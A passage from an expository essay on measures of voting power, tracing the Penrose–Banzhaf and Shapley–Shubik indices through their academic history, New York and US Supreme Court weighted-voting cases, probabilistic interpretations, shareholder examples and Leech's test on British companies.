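Under the 1958 weights, any two of the three supervisors from Hempstead and North Hempstead could pass a measure. Any one of them voting with Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach had at most 14 votes, two short of the quota, so those three municipalities never had a swing.

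By 1964 Oyster Bay had 28 votes and had gained the power that North Hempstead had lost. A Hempstead supervisor with the support of North Hempstead, Glen Cove and Long Beach had 56 votes, again two short of a majority. North Hempstead therefore had no power, although it had about two-thirds as many votes as either Hempstead supervisor. In both years three supervisors had a ψ of 1/2 and the other three were dummies.

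### From a count to a probability

Banzhaf counted the same swings as Penrose, but his explanation of what the count meant changed over three articles, which Felsenthal and Machover have compared. In 1965 he counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome. He wrote, "No assumptions are made as to the relative likelihood of any combination". This left a gap in his argument, because it is not obvious why each combination should count once if some might be far more common than others.

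In 1966 Banzhaf wrote that all combinations were "equally possible" a priori, and that an objective measure therefore had to treat them as equally significant. In his 1968 study of the Electoral College, he called them "equally likely", and now defined a person's voting power as the fraction of all possible combinations in which they could change the outcome by changing their vote.

Taken literally, that fraction is ψ, because each swing accounts for two of the 2^n combinations. But Banzhaf immediately restated the definition as a ratio between two voters, his main interest throughout. The choice of total to divide by doesn't affect that ratio.

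That may be why Banzhaf never divided each voter's swings by the total for all voters, the step that produced the index named after him. Felsenthal and Machover found that his followers introduced this step, though they could not establish who did it first. The index was already being attributed to him by 1976, when Walther's Cornell thesis, *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, defined it as a share of all swings and stated that Banzhaf had introduced it in the 1965 article. Textbook material such as Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* also credits that article with defining the index.

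Banzhaf knew the work of Shapley and Shubik, but in 1965 he rejected their index, saying that it relied on unreasonable assumptions about how legislatures work. A year later he claimed that his own measure was "substantially in accord" with one that mathematicians and political scientists generally accepted, and his footnotes show that he meant the Shapley–Shubik index. He repeated the claim in 1968. By then he had help from Shapley and the mathematician Irwin Mann, who had used the Shapley–Shubik index for one version of the Electoral College calculation.

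Banzhaf reported that the two methods gave similar results for large numbers of voters. Felsenthal and Machover call this claim false, or at best misleading. The two methods can differ widely in a body with a few heavy voters and very many light ones, such as a company with two or three large shareholders. A judge who relied on Banzhaf's articles of 1966 and 1968 would have had little reason to suspect that two rival measures existed.

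### Rae, Coleman and Barry

In 1969 the American political scientist Douglas Rae looked for the voting rule that would least often defeat a voter he called Ego, either by rejecting a proposal Ego supported or by passing one Ego opposed. Making defeats as rare as possible is the same as making r, the measure of success in Penrose's identity, as large as possible. Rae considered only bodies whose members have equal votes.

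Rae's figures differ slightly from r because he assumed that one of the members had made the proposal, and so left out the division in which everyone votes no. In a three-member body that decides by simple majority, each member prevails in six of the eight divisions, but in five of seven by Rae's count. He seems not to have known of Penrose's or Banzhaf's work.

Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it in a paper he wrote in 1968 and published in 1971. He discussed Shapley and Shubik at length but apparently did not know of Banzhaf. He also left Banzhaf out of another paper on power in 1973. Felsenthal and Machover find this strange, since Banzhaf was by then a public figure in the field.

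They are also puzzled that Coleman never combined his two powers into one. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, ψ, is the power to prevent action times the proportion of divisions in which a proposal passes, plus the power to initiate action times the proportion in which it fails. For France in 1958, this gives (10/14 × 14/64) + (10/50 × 50/64), or 5/16.

By the late 1970s, researchers were criticising each other's work without knowing where the ideas came from. In 1977 Ron Johnston studied the European Community with an index he had adapted from Coleman and Rae. It was the Banzhaf index, but Michael Laver did not recognise it and thought Johnston had invented it. Laver objected that if three parties could each bring down a coalition, the index gave each a full point, when they should share the credit.

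Johnston replied that he had not devised the index, but he changed it to meet the objection. His version, known as the Johnston index, divides one point among all the decisive members of each winning coalition. Felsenthal and Machover think it has no coherent justification, because Johnston corrected a count of influence with a rule for sharing out winnings.

In 1979 Dubey and Shapley proved the identity that links r and ψ, and remarked that for several years nobody had recognized Rae's index as the Banzhaf index "in disguise". They overlooked Penrose, who had stated the identity 33 years earlier.

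In his 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick, with no coherent theoretical underpinnings". One of his complaints was that it treats power as a fixed total for the members to divide. That is true of β but not of ψ, and Barry did not know that β came from ψ.

Barry then proposed a measure based on the formula success = luck + decisiveness. If all divisions are equally likely, a voter's success is r, luck is one half and decisiveness is ψ/2, which is Penrose's 1946 definition, so Barry had reinvented the measure behind the index he was attacking. He also repeated much of Coleman's argument against Shapley and Shubik, apparently without knowing of Coleman's paper.

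### The recovery of Penrose's work

Penrose's name survived in a few places. In 1975 G. Fielding and H. Liebeck credited him with the square-root rule, but not with the measure of power. Peter Morriss learned of Penrose's work from their article, and in his 1987 book, *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, he gave Penrose full credit and defended his approach. Researchers on voting paid the book little attention, perhaps because its title suggested pure philosophy.

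Felsenthal and Machover learned of Penrose's work through Morriss's book in 1995. In a paper that year, they concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable measure of a priori voting power. In 1998 they reversed their position in an article with William Zwicker and published the first book devoted entirely to measuring voting power.

They took part in the later events and have a side in the dispute. Their account of who knew what is still convincing, because it relies mostly on published texts and the references in them, and because they report their own mistakes. They also argue that the neglect of Penrose distorted the theory as well as delaying it. That is harder to judge, since nobody can say how the theory would have developed if game theorists had read him.

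### New York's courts adopt the measure

New York's judges took up Banzhaf's work almost at once, while academics were still overlooking each other's work. In 1966 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, approved a weighted voting plan "solely as a temporary expedient" in *Graham v. Board of Supervisors of Erie County*. In 1967 it decided *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, which concerned permanent plans for Washington and Saratoga counties. Banzhaf submitted an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case.

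Washington County's largest town, Kingsbury, had 11,012 people, and its smallest, Dresden, had 426. The county proposed to give each town one vote for every 279 residents, with a maximum of 15 votes per supervisor. Kingsbury would have had three supervisors with 13 votes each, while Dresden would have had one with two votes.

Chief Judge Stanley Fuld adopted Banzhaf's standard, which measures a legislator's power by the ability to affect the result by voting rather than by the number of votes. If one legislator represented 60% of the people and cast 60% of the votes, the plan would be invalid, because that legislator would have all the power under simple majority. A plan would also be invalid if a legislator who represented 5% of the people could never cast a decisive vote. Fuld set aside persuasion, expertise and reputation, which always make some legislators more influential than others.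 Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a plan was fair, so the counties had to obtain computer analyses and prove that their plans were fair.

Fuld wrote that, ideally, a legislator's chance of casting the decisive vote should match the constituency's share of the population. Read literally, this is usually impossible, because population shares add up to 100% and the chances of being decisive generally do not. To apply the test, an analyst has to convert each legislator's swings into a share of all swings, as the rescaled index does. The ruling may be one reason why the rescaled index became popular. Walther used it to analyse the boards of four New York counties and to propose new weights for them.

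Judge Charles Breitel dissented. He agreed that weighted voting tends to give large districts more than their fair share of influence, but he thought that anyone who called a plan unconstitutional should have to prove it. Equal districts had drawbacks too, because they would require either a very large board or merging small towns with bigger neighbours. He also wanted to leave counties some room to experiment.

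Many counties were willing to pay for the computer analyses. By Walther's count, at least 22 of the 57 counties outside New York City had weighted voting in 1976. Nassau still used it after repeated lawsuits. In *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, considered a plan under which Hempstead's supervisors could not pass a measure without support from another municipality, even though Hempstead had 56.27% of the population. The state's highest court upheld the plan the next year.

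By 1982 Nassau's six supervisors had 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6 votes, and a measure needed 65 of the 108 to pass. They had 15, 13, 11, 9, 3 and 1 swings out of the 32 possible combinations of the other five supervisors' votes, so the Board no longer had any dummies. A bare majority would have been 55 votes, which Hempstead's two supervisors could have reached by themselves. In *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984), a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to this plan.

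### The Supreme Court declines

The U.S. Supreme Court was less receptive. Banzhaf was one of the challengers' lawyers in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a case about Marion County, Indiana, which contains Indianapolis. Each voter in the county voted for all eight of its state senators and all fifteen of its representatives, while voters in many other districts elected only one of each.

The challengers argued that this gave Marion County's voters too much power. A voter's chance of deciding an election falls as the district grows, but less than proportionally. In the Supreme Court's illustration, a voter in a district of three is decisive in 4 of the 8 possible divisions of the vote, or 50%, and a voter in a district of nine in 140 of 512, or 27%. Tripling the population reduces the chance by less than half. On this reasoning, if the district of three has one representative, the district of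 nine should have about two, not three.

The Court did not dispute the mathematics but called the position "a theoretical one" because it ignored party, race and how people had voted before. Nobody had shown that the supposed advantage affected real elections.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing separately, calculated how much the result depended on its assumptions. Among 300,000 voters who are equally likely to choose either candidate, each has a 0.00146 chance of being decisive. If each voter has a 50.5% chance of choosing one particular candidate, the chance of being decisive falls by a factor of about a million by Harlan's calculation, though the exact factor is nearer three million. If instead 15,000 voters are committed to one candidate and 10,000 to the other, the chance falls by a factor of about 10^20.

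Harlan wrote that the same criticism applied "with even greater force" to his colleagues' rulings on equal population, which also ignored party and voting habits. He thought the Court should never have tried to restructure state elections, and certainly not to equalise a quantity it couldn't define.

### The New York City Board of Estimate

The Supreme Court decided the last major case, *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris*, on 22 March 1989, in a lawsuit that began in 1981. Secondary accounts disagree about the case. Felsenthal and Machover date it to 1978 and describe it as a rejection of weighted voting, but the ruling was narrower than that.

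The Board of Estimate controlled New York City's contracts and land use and shared control of its budget with the city council. The mayor and two other officials elected citywide had two votes each, and the five borough presidents had one each. Brooklyn, with 2.2 million people, therefore had the same vote as Staten Island, with about 350,000, and residents of Brooklyn sued.

This time the city used the Banzhaf index in its defence. Courts measured inequality as the gap between the best and worst represented districts, as a percentage of the ideal. The lower courts looked only at the borough presidents and found a gap of 132.9%. The Supreme Court also counted the citywide officials and accepted a figure of 78%. The city combined the index with the square-root rule to argue that the gap was only 30.8%.

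The Supreme Court slightly misdescribed the city's calculation. It gave 552 as the number of voting combinations in which any one member could affect the outcome, but eight members can vote in only 256 ways. The 552 is the sum of all the members' swings, with each swing counted twice. Each citywide official accounted for 104 of the 552, or 18.8%, and each borough president for 48, or 8.7%. These percentages are values of β. The corresponding values of ψ were 52/128 and 24/128, or about 41% and 19%.

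Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, rejected the index mainly because the right to vote has value in itself, whatever a person's mathematical chance of deciding an election, and because the index ignored party, race and voting habits and did not reflect how the Board actually worked. White conceded that the Court's own method might be imperfect and that it also did not examine how legislatures work in practice, but it did guarantee districts of roughly equal size.

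The Board's overall record looked nothing like random voting. Charo (1985), in *Designing Mathematical Models to Describe One-Person, One-Vote Compliance by Unique Governmental Structures*, reported that 96.83% of its 13,380 votes between February 1980 and March 1983 were unanimous, whereas eight people tossing coins would all agree less than 1% of the time. In the 424 split votes, however, the three citywide officials voted together 111 times, or 26%, close to the 24% that coin tossing would predict. They do not seem to have formed a standing alliance, at least on contested questions.

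The choice of method affected the size of the measured inequality, but a different method might not have saved the Board. Justice Harry Blackmun suspected that the Court was right to reject the index, and added that even a gap of 30.8% was too large to be constitutional. New York City abolished the Board in 1990.

### Weighted voting after 1989

The ruling did not forbid weighted voting. The borough presidents had equal votes even though their boroughs differed in population, so the Court did not have to consider a plan that matched votes to population. But counties could no longer count on the federal courts to accept Banzhaf's index as proof that such a plan was fair.

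Nassau's residents sued again, and their complaint in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993) described the Board's system as a "weighted voting method devised by Prof. John F. Banzhaf III", although Banzhaf had become known for arguing that weighted voting didn't work. The federal district court found the system unconstitutional, and in 1996 a legislature of nineteen members, each elected from a separate district, replaced the Board.

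Some other counties in New York still use weighted voting, though it is unclear how many of those in Walther's count do. According to Prisoners of the Census, its appeal is that every town has its own representative while decisions still reflect population. The title of Norman Williams's article *Resurrecting Weighted Voting* (2024) suggests that legal scholars have not abandoned the idea.

The Ballot Access News article *Cayuga County, New York, Debates Weighted Voting versus Equal Population Districts* describes a county legislature whose fifteen members cast between 47 and 81 votes each. Democrats there proposed replacing the system with equal districts. If this legislature decides by simple majority, it cannot contain a dummy. Setting aside the member with 47 votes, the other fourteen can be divided into two groups of seven. Exchanging one member for another changes a group's total by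 at most 34 votes, so a series of exchanges can always bring one group to within 47 votes of a majority without reaching it. The weakest member can then complete the majority, and so has a swing. The same argument does not cover Nassau's smaller municipalities, because the gaps between its supervisors' weights were much larger than the smallest weights.

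## The Shapley–Shubik index: counting pivots in orders of voters

In the index that Shapley and Shubik published in 1954, written φ (the Greek letter phi), voters join a coalition one at a time. The voter who makes the coalition strong enough to win is the pivot. A voter's φ is the proportion of all possible orders in which that voter is the pivot. Every order has exactly one pivot, so the values of φ add up to 1 without rescaling.

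The idea comes from a paper Shapley had published a year earlier, about games in which players gain by cooperating and must divide the proceeds. Suppose the players arrive in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all the orders. Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms, as Kurz and Napel (2018) recount in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*. To apply the value to a voting rule, let a winning coalition earn 1 and any other set of voters earn 0. An arrival then adds 1 if it turns a losing set into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. A voter's Shapley value is therefore the share of orders in which that voter is the pivot.

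### From orders to swings

The rule [3; 2, 1, 1] has three members and so six orders.

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A is the pivot in four orders, and B and C in one each, so their values of φ are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their values of β were 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A has four times the power of B on the Shapley–Shubik index and three times on the Banzhaf index.

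Listing orders soon becomes impractical. Six members have 720 orders, and fifteen have more than a trillion. Fortunately φ can also be worked out from swings. Suppose voter i has a swing when a particular set of s others votes yes. Then i is the pivot in every order that begins with those s voters, continues with i and ends with the remaining n − s − 1. The first group can line up in s! ways and the last in (n − s − 1)! ways, out of n! orders altogether. (The symbol s! means s × (s − 1) × ... × 1, and 0! is 1.) Hence

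φ_i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where S again runs over every set without i, and s is its size. The formula for ψ is the same except that every swing has the weight 1/2^(n−1), however many others vote yes.

In a body of five voters, ψ gives each swing a weight of 1/16. Under φ, the weight is 1/5 if none or all four of the others vote yes, 1/20 if one or three do, and 1/30 if two do. A voter is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or last, so each possible number of predecessors gets a total weight of 1/5. That weight is divided equally among the sets of predecessors of that size. The only set with no members gets the full 1/5, while each of the six possible pairs gets 1/30.

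Coleman objected to this weighting in his paper on the power of collectivities. If the aim is to measure a voter's ability to turn defeat into victory, it isn't obvious why a swing should count for more when the other voters are nearly unanimous.

In the Council of 1958, every swing had two, three or four other yes voters. The weight is 1/60 for a swing with two or three and 1/30 for a swing with four.

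| Member | Swings with 2, 3 and 4 other yes voters | φ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 1, 5, 4 | 7/30 (23.3%) | 5/21 (23.8%) |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0, 3, 3 | 3/20 (15.0%) | 1/7 (14.3%) |
| Luxembourg | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

France had 14/9 times Belgium's power according to φ and 15/9 times according to β. Belgium did slightly better under φ because half of its swings carried double weight, compared with four in ten of France's.

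### One shared probability, or one for each voter

ψ is the chance of being decisive when every voter tosses a fair coin. In 1977 the American mathematician Philip Straffin found a way to read φ, too, as a chance of being decisive. Only the assumption about the voters changes.

Suppose that all the voters have the same probability p of voting yes on a given proposal, and that once p is fixed they vote independently. The chance that a particular set of s others votes yes, while the remaining n − s − 1 vote no, is

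p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s−1).

Now suppose that nobody knows p, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging over p gives

∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s−1) dp = s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the weight that φ gives to a swing with s other yes voters. Adding up these chances over all of voter i's swings gives φ_i.

We can find the integral without calculus. Suppose each of the n − 1 other voters gets a random number between 0 and 1 and votes yes if it is below p. Each then votes yes with probability p, as required. But p is also a random number between 0 and 1, so all n! orders of the n numbers are equally likely, and p in effect takes voter i's place in the order. The yes voters are exactly a given set of s voters when their numbers come before p and everyone else's come after it, which happens in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders.

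If each voter instead has a separate p, drawn independently of the others, the answer is ψ. Each voter's p averages 1/2, and because the draws are independent, we can multiply the averages. Every set of yes voters among the others then has the same probability, 1/2^(n−1).

Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A is decisive unless B and C both vote no. If all voters have the same probability p of voting yes, A's chance of being decisive is 1 − (1 − p)^2, which averages 2/3. B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p) and averages 1/6. If each voter has a separate probability, the average chances are 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, which are their values of ψ.

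In both models, each voter, taken alone, is as likely to vote yes as no, but the models differ in how often voters agree. Two voters with separate probabilities agree half the time, while two who share an unknown p agree two-thirds of the time. A shared p could stand for how good a proposal looks to everyone, so φ suits voters who judge proposals by similar standards, and ψ suits voters whose opinions are unrelated.

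Leech, in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, concluded that φ needs stronger conditions than ψ, because all the voters must take their probability from one uniform distribution. For ψ, any independent draws that average 1/2 are enough, including the case where every p is exactly 1/2.

### Does anyone really queue up to vote?

Shapley and Shubik explained their index by imagining that people who all support a bill vote for it in random order, and the one who completes the majority gets the credit. They wrote that a real ballot would "in all probability be quite different", and called the scheme "just a convenient conceptual device". They suggested thinking of the order as a ranking by enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first. Straffin reprinted the passage in *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988). In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*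 (2000), Felsenthal and Machover thought later writers had ignored the warning that the scheme was only a conceptual device.

The queue has problems if taken literally. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, points out that votes may be secret or simultaneous, in which case no member comes before another. If votes are public, members have a reason to manoeuvre for the pivotal place, so the order will not be random. Some members may also never vote yes.

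Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already made that last complaint in 1957, and it has a good answer. If the voters are called in random order and each votes yes or no, the pivot can be defined as the voter whose vote settles whether the motion passes or fails. When all three members vote no under [3; 2, 1, 1], A is the pivot in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, the same figures as when they all vote yes. Mann and Shapley noticed in 1960 that a voter's chance of being the pivot in this sense equals φ whenever the voters act independently and share the same probability of voting yes, whatever that probability is.

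Kurz and Napel showed that a member's chance of settling the outcome equals φ under every voting rule if and only if the probability of a division depends only on how many members vote yes. The votes therefore need not be independent. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of the three members votes yes, and each is equally likely to be the one. If it is A, then B and C settle the outcome in three orders each. If it is B or C, A settles it in all six. A therefore settles the outcome in twelve of the eighteen cases, and B and C in three each, which again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

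When every voter tosses a fair coin, φ is a voter's chance of settling the roll call and ψ is the voter's chance of being decisive. Both indices therefore follow from the same assumption about votes, but they are the chances of different events. For example, if three equal members all vote yes, the second one called settles the outcome, although nobody is decisive.

The roll call still needs a random order, which most real votes don't have. Napel gives a better reason to care about order, which is that members often negotiate a proposal before they vote on it. If supporters sign up in order of enthusiasm, the pivot is the least enthusiastic member whose support is necessary, and is therefore most able to demand concessions.

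Napel also describes a version in which the members choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, instead of queuing, and each has a favourite point. Under simple majority, the only proposal that no other can beat is the favourite of the weighted median member, who is the pivot when the members are ordered from lowest favourite to highest. If the favourites come independently from the same continuous distribution, every order is equally likely, and a member's φ is the chance that the group chooses that member's favourite.

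That gives the order a meaning, but only if the members disagree along a single line and are all equally likely to hold extreme views. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that such a stable scale exists in the Council of the European Union, where two governments may be far apart on fishing and close together on something else. They regard all such accounts as mere representations, and think φ can be justified only by the axioms behind the Shapley value. In their view, φ estimates a voter's share of a prize, not influence over decisions.

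### Where the indices part

The two indices can differ greatly when some voters have a veto. In the UN Security Council, ignoring abstentions, each permanent member has 848 swings and each of the other members has 84. Their β values are 16.7% and 1.7%, a ratio of about ten to one. Their φ values are 19.6% and 0.19%, a ratio of 105 to one.

The weights explain the gap. One of the ten non-permanent members has a swing only when exactly eight others vote yes, and each such swing has a weight of 1/45,045 in φ. A permanent member also has a swing when all fourteen others vote yes. That one swing has a weight of 1/15, which is over 35 times a non-permanent member's entire φ.

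The indices also disagree, in the opposite direction, about a large shareholder in a company with many small ones. Suppose one holder owns a third of the votes, a great many tiny holders own the other two-thirds, and a resolution needs half the votes. The large holder has a swing when the tiny holders supply at least 1/6 of all the votes but less than 1/2.

φ is the large holder's chance of being the pivot when everyone lines up in random order. There are so many tiny holders that their votes are spread evenly along the line. If the large holder stands a fraction t of the way along, the tiny holders in front own t × 2/3 of the votes. The large holder is the pivot when this amount is between 1/6 and 1/2, that is, when t is between 1/4 and 3/4. All positions are equally likely, so φ is 1/2. The same reasoning gives φ = w ÷ (1 − w) for a single large holder with any share w below one half.

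To find ψ, let the tiny holders toss coins. Almost exactly half of their votes will be yes, or 1/3 of all the votes, which is in the middle of the range where the large holder has a swing. With m tiny holders of equal size, the standard deviation of their yes votes is 1/(3√m) of the total. The large holder loses the swing only if the yes votes miss their average by 1/6, or √m/2 standard deviations. That becomes ever less likely as m grows, so ψ tends to 1. A hundred tiny holders are already plenty:

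| Tiny holders | Voting rule | φ of large holder | ψ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [8; 5, 1, ..., 1] | 45.5% | 89.1% | 55.9% |
| 100 | [76; 50, 1, ..., 1] | 49.5% | over 99.9999% | over 99.99% |
| Limit | | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The argument for ψ also works if the large holder owns less than a third. With a quota of one half, ψ approaches 1 for any fixed share as the number of small holders grows. Someone with 1% of the votes, facing 40,000 equal small holders, would be decisive about 96% of the time, while their φ would be about 1%. It is hard to believe that 1% of a company's votes nearly amounts to control. The result depends on the 40,000 small holders splitting almost exactly in half, as they would if each tossed a coin.

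The quota matters just as much. If a resolution needs three-quarters of the votes to pass, ψ for the holder with a third of the votes tends to 0, because that holder and half of the tiny ones together have only two-thirds. The large holder's φ falls only to 3/8.

Shapley and Shubik remarked in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* that small holders have more power per share than large ones when there are two big interests of equal size. Suppose two large holders own a third of the shares each, many tiny holders own the remaining third together, and the quota is one half. Then φ is 1/4 for each large holder and 1/2 for the tiny holders together. ψ is 1/2 for each large holder, because the tiny holders decide whenever the two disagree. But β tends to 0 for each large holder as the number of tiny holders increases. Although each tiny holder has only a slight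 chance of being decisive, the sum of those chances grows without limit, and β divides by that sum.

### A test on British companies

Companies are useful for comparing the indices because people in finance have opinions about how large a shareholding gives control. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), Leech used those opinions as a benchmark for φ and β.

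The sample consisted of 444 large British companies, none with a majority shareholder. For each company, Leech had data on every holding above 0.25% in 1985 or 1986, typically 27 holdings that made up about two-thirds of the shares. The sizes of the smaller holdings were unknown, so Leech calculated each index under two extreme assumptions. In the concentrated case, the remaining shares were in blocks of 0.25%, the largest size possible, while in the dispersed case they belonged to infinitely many tiny holders.

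The benchmark came from two main sources. In their 1932 study of large American corporations, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means set the threshold for working control at about 20% of the votes. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling holding as 30% or more. Leech concluded that a good index for the largest shareholder should almost always be close to 1 when the holding is above 30%, often between 20% and 30%, sometimes between 15% and 20%, and almost never below 15%. The index should also vary with the size of the second-largest holding.

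These are the results for the largest shareholder in the concentrated case:

| Largest holding | Companies | Median φ | Median β | φ of 0.95 or more | β of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 2 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 | 11 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0 | 4 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

A rival of nearly equal size can reduce a shareholder's β much more than their φ. In both the insurer Sun Life and the retailer Liberty, the largest shareholder had between 22% and 23% of the votes. The second-largest had only 3.5% in Sun Life, but in Liberty they had almost exactly as much as the largest, who therefore couldn't be in control. The largest shareholder's φ was 28% in Sun Life and 25% in Liberty, while their β was 98% in Sun Life and 20% in Liberty.

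Leech rejected φ as a measure of shareholders' power and found no reason to reject β. The case against φ is strong on these criteria, since it stays far below 1 even for most holders with over 40%. But the evidence supports β less well than Leech's conclusion suggests, because β reached 0.95 in only 29 of the 49 companies with a holder above 30%, which is not "almost always". Leech allows for exceptions where a company has two or three very large holders, but that makes the test easier to pass.

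β was also more sensitive to the missing data. The largest shareholder in Berisford, a food and commodities group, had 5.8% of the votes. Their β was 8% in the concentrated case and 53% in the dispersed one, while their φ was 6% in both. A β of 53% for so small a holding looks like the 1% shareholder's problem again.

Leech assumed that good corporate governance stops powerful shareholders from taking private benefits, so that the votes concern what the company does and not who gets the profits. The study is therefore evidence about influence over decisions, and does not show how well φ would perform where the winners divide something among themselves.

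Leech mentions a few earlier tests, also unfavourable to φ. Riker looked at deputies who changed parties in the French National Assembly in 1953–54 and found no sign that they gained power as measured by φ. Brams compared the US House and Senate by the outcomes of their legislative disagreements and found more support for the Banzhaf index than for φ.

### When they nearly agree

For many bodies, the choice of index makes little difference. With only two voters, φ and ψ are identical because every swing has a weight of 1/2 in both. If all n voters are interchangeable, φ and β both give each of them 1/n. Under [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], an example from Napel, φ is 45% for the largest voter, 20% for the second and 11.7% for each of the others, while β is 44%, 20% and 12%.

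The two indices also usually agree closely in large bodies where nobody has a big share of the votes. The electronics company Plessey had the most dispersed ownership of Leech's illustrative companies, and its largest shareholder held 1.9%. In the concentrated case, where Plessey had 344 shareholders, φ and β matched to three decimal places for every holder Leech listed.

Penrose's claim that power ratios approach weight ratios as a body grows helps to explain this, because under certain conditions it holds for both indices. The new voters must come from a fixed set of types, each with its own weight, and each type must keep a share of the total. Abraham Neyman proved the claim for φ in 1982, for any quota short of unanimity, and Ines Lindner and Machover proved it for ψ in 2004, for simple majority. Where both results apply, φ and β therefore converge.

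The two indices rank voters in the same order under any weighted voting rule, even when their values differ. They can rank voters differently only if the rule cannot be expressed with weights. Napel gives a rare small example, taken from Straffin, in which a proposal has to pass two chambers. The first chamber has four members with one vote each and needs two votes to pass it. The second has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one each, and needs three. A member of the first chamber has a higher ψ than an ordinary member of the second (12/64 against 11/64) but a lower φ (9.3% against 10.5%).

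## Influence over decisions, or a share of a prize

Coleman had a more basic objection to the Shapley–Shubik index than the unequal weights it gives to swings. He thought it answered a question that most committees never face. In 1998 Felsenthal and Machover, writing with William Zwicker, turned this objection into the main conceptual argument against φ:

1. A member's power in a committee is their influence over whether proposals pass.
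2. When a proposal passes, the result is not usually a prize for the winners to divide.
3. φ estimates the share of such a prize that a member can expect.
4. Therefore φ does not usually measure a member's power in a committee.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who defends φ as a general measure of power has to reject at least one premise.

### Influence, success and luck

One could instead measure power by what members end up with, since influence is only useful for what it brings. Coleman saw this idea as the basis of the Shapley value. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, he described "the important identity between value and power", meaning that what a player can expect to get from a game is that player's power to affect it.

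Barry's work explains why people can get their way without having power. *Power and Luck* (2012), a critique of rational-choice theories of power, quotes his definition of power as the "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been", in the direction the person wants. By this definition, people who get their way only because others happen to want the same thing are lucky, not powerful. In Barry's formula, success (how often you get the outcome you want) is the sum of luck (how often you would have got it without trying) and decisiveness (the difference you make by trying).

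Suppose a committee of three votes on 100 proposals by simple majority, and member A gets their way on 90 of them. To separate luck from decisiveness, we can ask how often A would still have got the outcome they wanted if they had decided each vote by tossing a coin. If B and C always vote together and agree with A on 90 proposals, A's vote never matters. A would have got their way 90 times anyway, so all of A's success is luck.

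Now suppose that C always opposes A, while B still sides with A 90 times. In those 90 votes B and C cancel each other out, so A decides the result. If A had voted by tossing a coin, A would have got the outcome they wanted about 45 times, so half of A's success is luck and half is decisiveness.

Barry asked in his article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, and a member who cares only about results has no reason to prefer power. In *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, the game theorists Laruelle and Valenciano argue that success is the central issue for voters in a committee that can only accept or reject proposals from outside. They think research on voting power has focused too much on decisiveness.

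They are probably right about what members want, but that doesn't make success a measure of power. The designer of a voting rule can make a member decisive more often, but cannot make the other members agree with that member. For a priori comparisons, the choice between success and decisiveness also matters less than it seems, because by Penrose's identity a change of rule that raises a member's ψ also raises their success if all divisions are equally likely.

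### Public goods and private prizes

Coleman objected that the usual issue in a committee is control over what it does, not "a division of the spoils among the winners". Each action has its own consequences, and the members who voted for it cannot divide those consequences as they please.

Coleman gave water pollution as one example of a public nuisance. If a regional council votes to stop factories polluting a river, everyone who lives along it gets cleaner water, including the councillors who voted against the measure. The factory owners pay for it, whether or not they had a vote, and the winning councillors have nothing to divide among themselves.

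Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker named the two ideas of power that Coleman had contrasted. I-power, or power as influence, is a voter's capacity to affect whether a proposal passes. P-power, or power as a share of a prize, is how much a voter can expect to receive of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

The two ideas assume voters have different motives. Voters who care about policy judge each proposal on its merits, and the voting rule does not affect how they vote. Voters who care about office or other rewards want to be on the winning side whatever the proposal contains. The voting rule can affect their votes because it affects how good a deal they can get for their support.

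Shapley took the second view when he wrote that in such games "the acquisition of power is the payoff". The UN Security Council was one of his two examples. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the result of a Council vote is a public good or a public bad. It can help or harm all the members and many countries outside the Council, and the gains and losses need not add up to a fixed amount.

Secret ballots also show the difference between the two ideas. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, argues that P-power makes no sense when voting is secret, because members cannot check whether their partners kept an agreement to vote together and don't know who is entitled to a share. Influence needs no such agreement, and a voter in a secret ballot can be decisive even if no one finds out.

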